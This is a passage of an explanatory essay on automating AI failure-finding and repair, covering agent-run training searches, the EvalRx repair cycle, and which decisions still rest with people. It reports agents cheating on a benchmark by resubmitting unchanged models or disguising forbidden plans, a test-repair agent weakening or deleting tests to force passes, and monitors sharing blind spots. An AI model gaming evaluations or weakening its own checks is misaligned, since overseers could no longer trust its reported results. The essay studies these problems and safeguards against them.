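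The comparison favours the agents because they could try repeatedly, while the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. If all the methods were equally good and the scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 would typically look about eight points better than it was, and the best of four about three. Luck on that scale can't explain a 65-point difference, but repeated attempts might explain much of it. A fairer test would give researchers the same feedback and computing time.

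The agents didn't seem to need people to set their direction. When they started from one of the researchers' ideas in 30 further runs, they did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own. But agents in both sets of runs had read the same human research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

Before the search could run, people had to pick the failures, choose and validate the benchmarks, and decide which losses of general ability to check for. These choices mattered because when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

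Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), and the researchers excluded them. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the reported winning methods came from a flagged run. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the model that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8 and may share the agents' blind spots.

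The last experiment was closer to a laboratory's real work. Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the 65% may overstate how well it fixed the failures, and neither score covers other failures.

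### Running the whole cycle

*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines the steps in one agent. The agent starts with a model's answers to a labelled set of questions, looks for patterns in the errors and writes up to three hypotheses. It decides how to test each hypothesis before running the test, then looks for a repair. It first tries changing the prompt, then adding steps around the model, then temporarily changing the model's internal activity. Retraining is the last resort and needs a person's approval.

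EvalRx accepts a repair only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The test supports the diagnosis.
- The gain on the target failure exceeds a set minimum.
- The loss on other tasks stays within a set limit, compared with both the previous version and the original model.
- The repair is of a type that people have authorised.

Comparing each version with the original prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. If the limit is a one-point drop and each of five repairs lowers the score by 0.8 points, every repair passes a comparison with the version before it, but together they lower it by four points.

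Liu and colleagues tested EvalRx on text, images and sound. It improved 30 of 36 model-task combinations, and the average gain was 5.8 points. After EvalRx had one model transcribe charts and zoom in before answering questions about them, the model's accuracy on new examples rose from 49.2% to 79.7%. The repair corrected 45 wrong answers but made six correct answers wrong.

The diagnoses have weaker evidence behind them than the repairs. In these experiments, EvalRx tested its hypotheses on the same examples that had suggested them, because there were too few to set some aside. Choosing a test in advance doesn't make up for that. On one set of audio questions, EvalRx could not support any of its explanations, but a repair based on them still raised accuracy from 43.0% to 60.2%. A team can use a repair without knowing why it works, but it will be harder to predict when the repair will stop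 working. Liu and colleagues have not yet compared EvalRx with a search that skips the diagnosis, so it is unclear how much the diagnosis helps.

### Which decisions people still make

The table compares the human and machine work at each step of the cycle.

| Step | What software did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Search | *HiBug2* named attributes and listed error slices | Correct labels, a minimum size and a threshold |
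| State a hypothesis | Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator named the planted behaviour in up to 58% of runs | The behaviours, and an answer key to check the guesses |
| Confirm | Liu and colleagues' agent wrote and ran the tests | Correct answers and the rules for accepting evidence |
| Rank | *HiBug2* sorted slices by score | Any judgement of how much harm a failure does |
| Mitigate | Chen and colleagues' agents invented and tested repairs | The failures, the benchmarks and the limits on side effects |
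| Retest | Liu and colleagues' agent compared new versions with old ones | The loss that is acceptable elsewhere |
| Release | Software recommended versions that passed | Approval |

In all of these experiments, somebody had decided in advance what counts as a failure. Software can apply that standard well. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models go along with breaches of research integrity, two AI judges each agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 91% of the time, while any two annotators agreed with each other about 92% of the time. Agreement tends to fall when the standard is vague. In *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, agreement was 94% overall but only 81.6% on whether an assistant's unrequested help was beneficial. Someone also has to write the standard, and people may disagree about what it should be. For example, one of AuditBench's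 planted behaviours is withholding information from users who might harm animals, which some people would consider a fault and others a virtue.

Software is less trustworthy at deciding whether a test is valid, especially if it benefits from the answer. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that repairs failing software tests. It sometimes weakened or deleted a test, which produced a pass without showing that the software worked. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a safeguard against this in an industrial system whose agents revise their own working procedures. The agents can't change the test data or the rules for accepting a revision, and a person approves each revision before it goes into use.

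Even careful researchers can produce an unreliable test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, and only seven clearly showed the behaviour their makers had planted. An investigator that found nothing in the other six might have been right but would have been scored as wrong under the answer key.

People still formally judge *how severe a failure is*, but they may leave that judgment to the software. Park and colleagues had 71 students audit a shopping assistant with and without AI help. The software suggested attacks, flagged possible failures, rated their severity and drafted reports. The students had the final say on everything they submitted. With help, their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But their severity ratings matched the software's on 81% of the replies it flagged, and they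 submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

Some of that agreement may be because the software was right. But it flagged 275 of 310 replies, and the study counted 51 successful attacks. Students rated 43% of replies as high or critical in severity with help and 14% without it. A rise in successful attacks explains some of that increase, but probably not all of it. A team can get an independent human judgement by asking for it before showing the software's rating.

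In these systems, people still decide whether to release a model, at least for large changes. EvalRx can approve a new prompt by itself once people have set its limits, but a person must approve retraining, raise those limits or deploy the result. The need for human approval therefore depends on the type of repair, which is a rough guide to risk because a new prompt, like retraining, can change how a model treats every user.

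### Will machines take over these decisions too?

There are serious reasons to think that the steps that still need a person will eventually run without one. People already can't keep up with the volume, since nobody is going to read 11,357 slices or check the code of 1,601 training methods. AI judges can apply a written standard about as consistently as people do. And if reviewers approve nearly every draft unchanged, their approval adds little except delay. On this view, people make the remaining decisions only because the tools are still weak, just as people had to name clusters until language models could do it.

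Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which new failures a future system will have, and building software that turns a few examples of a failure into a full test. Both would give machines more of the choice of what to test. Models have also begun to judge the audits. The system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 each include Claude's review of the alignment assessment.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents could take over more of the work over time. At first, people set the goals, judge whether experiments measure the right thing and combine the evidence into an overall assessment. Later, agents invent the measures and write more and more of the assessment. People then act like a funding body, reading the results and deciding what to support.

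Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make kinds of mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't know to look for them. In most research, later results expose such errors, but with a dangerous model, they might not be discovered until the model has caused harm.

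Evidence from several tests is also hard to combine. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three will miss one dangerous model in 1,000. But if half of each test's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about one in 20. Agents built on the same model are likely to share blind spots, so treating their findings as independent could make the chance that they all miss a dangerous model look 50 times smaller than it is. Human reviewers share biases too, so this is a stronger argument for using different kinds of reviewers than for using only people.

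These objections are stronger for some of the four decisions than for others. A machine could learn to recognise invalid tests, because researchers can plant faults in tests and count how many it finds, much as AuditBench does with behaviours. Judging severity is harder to automate, because it depends partly on how much weight to give different people's interests, and there is no answer key for that. The same is true of deciding what counts as a failure. A model might predict what most people would say, but a majority can overlook harm to a minority, as some of the WeAudit reports showed.

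A company could also let software decide on releases. Someone would still have to choose the software's rule and answer for the consequences, but they would be deciding in advance for many releases at once. Before relying on the software, the company could give it the evidence from past releases, without the outcomes, and see which ones it would have stopped. If the software uses a current AI model, the company would need to test it on cases that it never published, because the model's training data probably includes the outcomes of well-known cases such as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.
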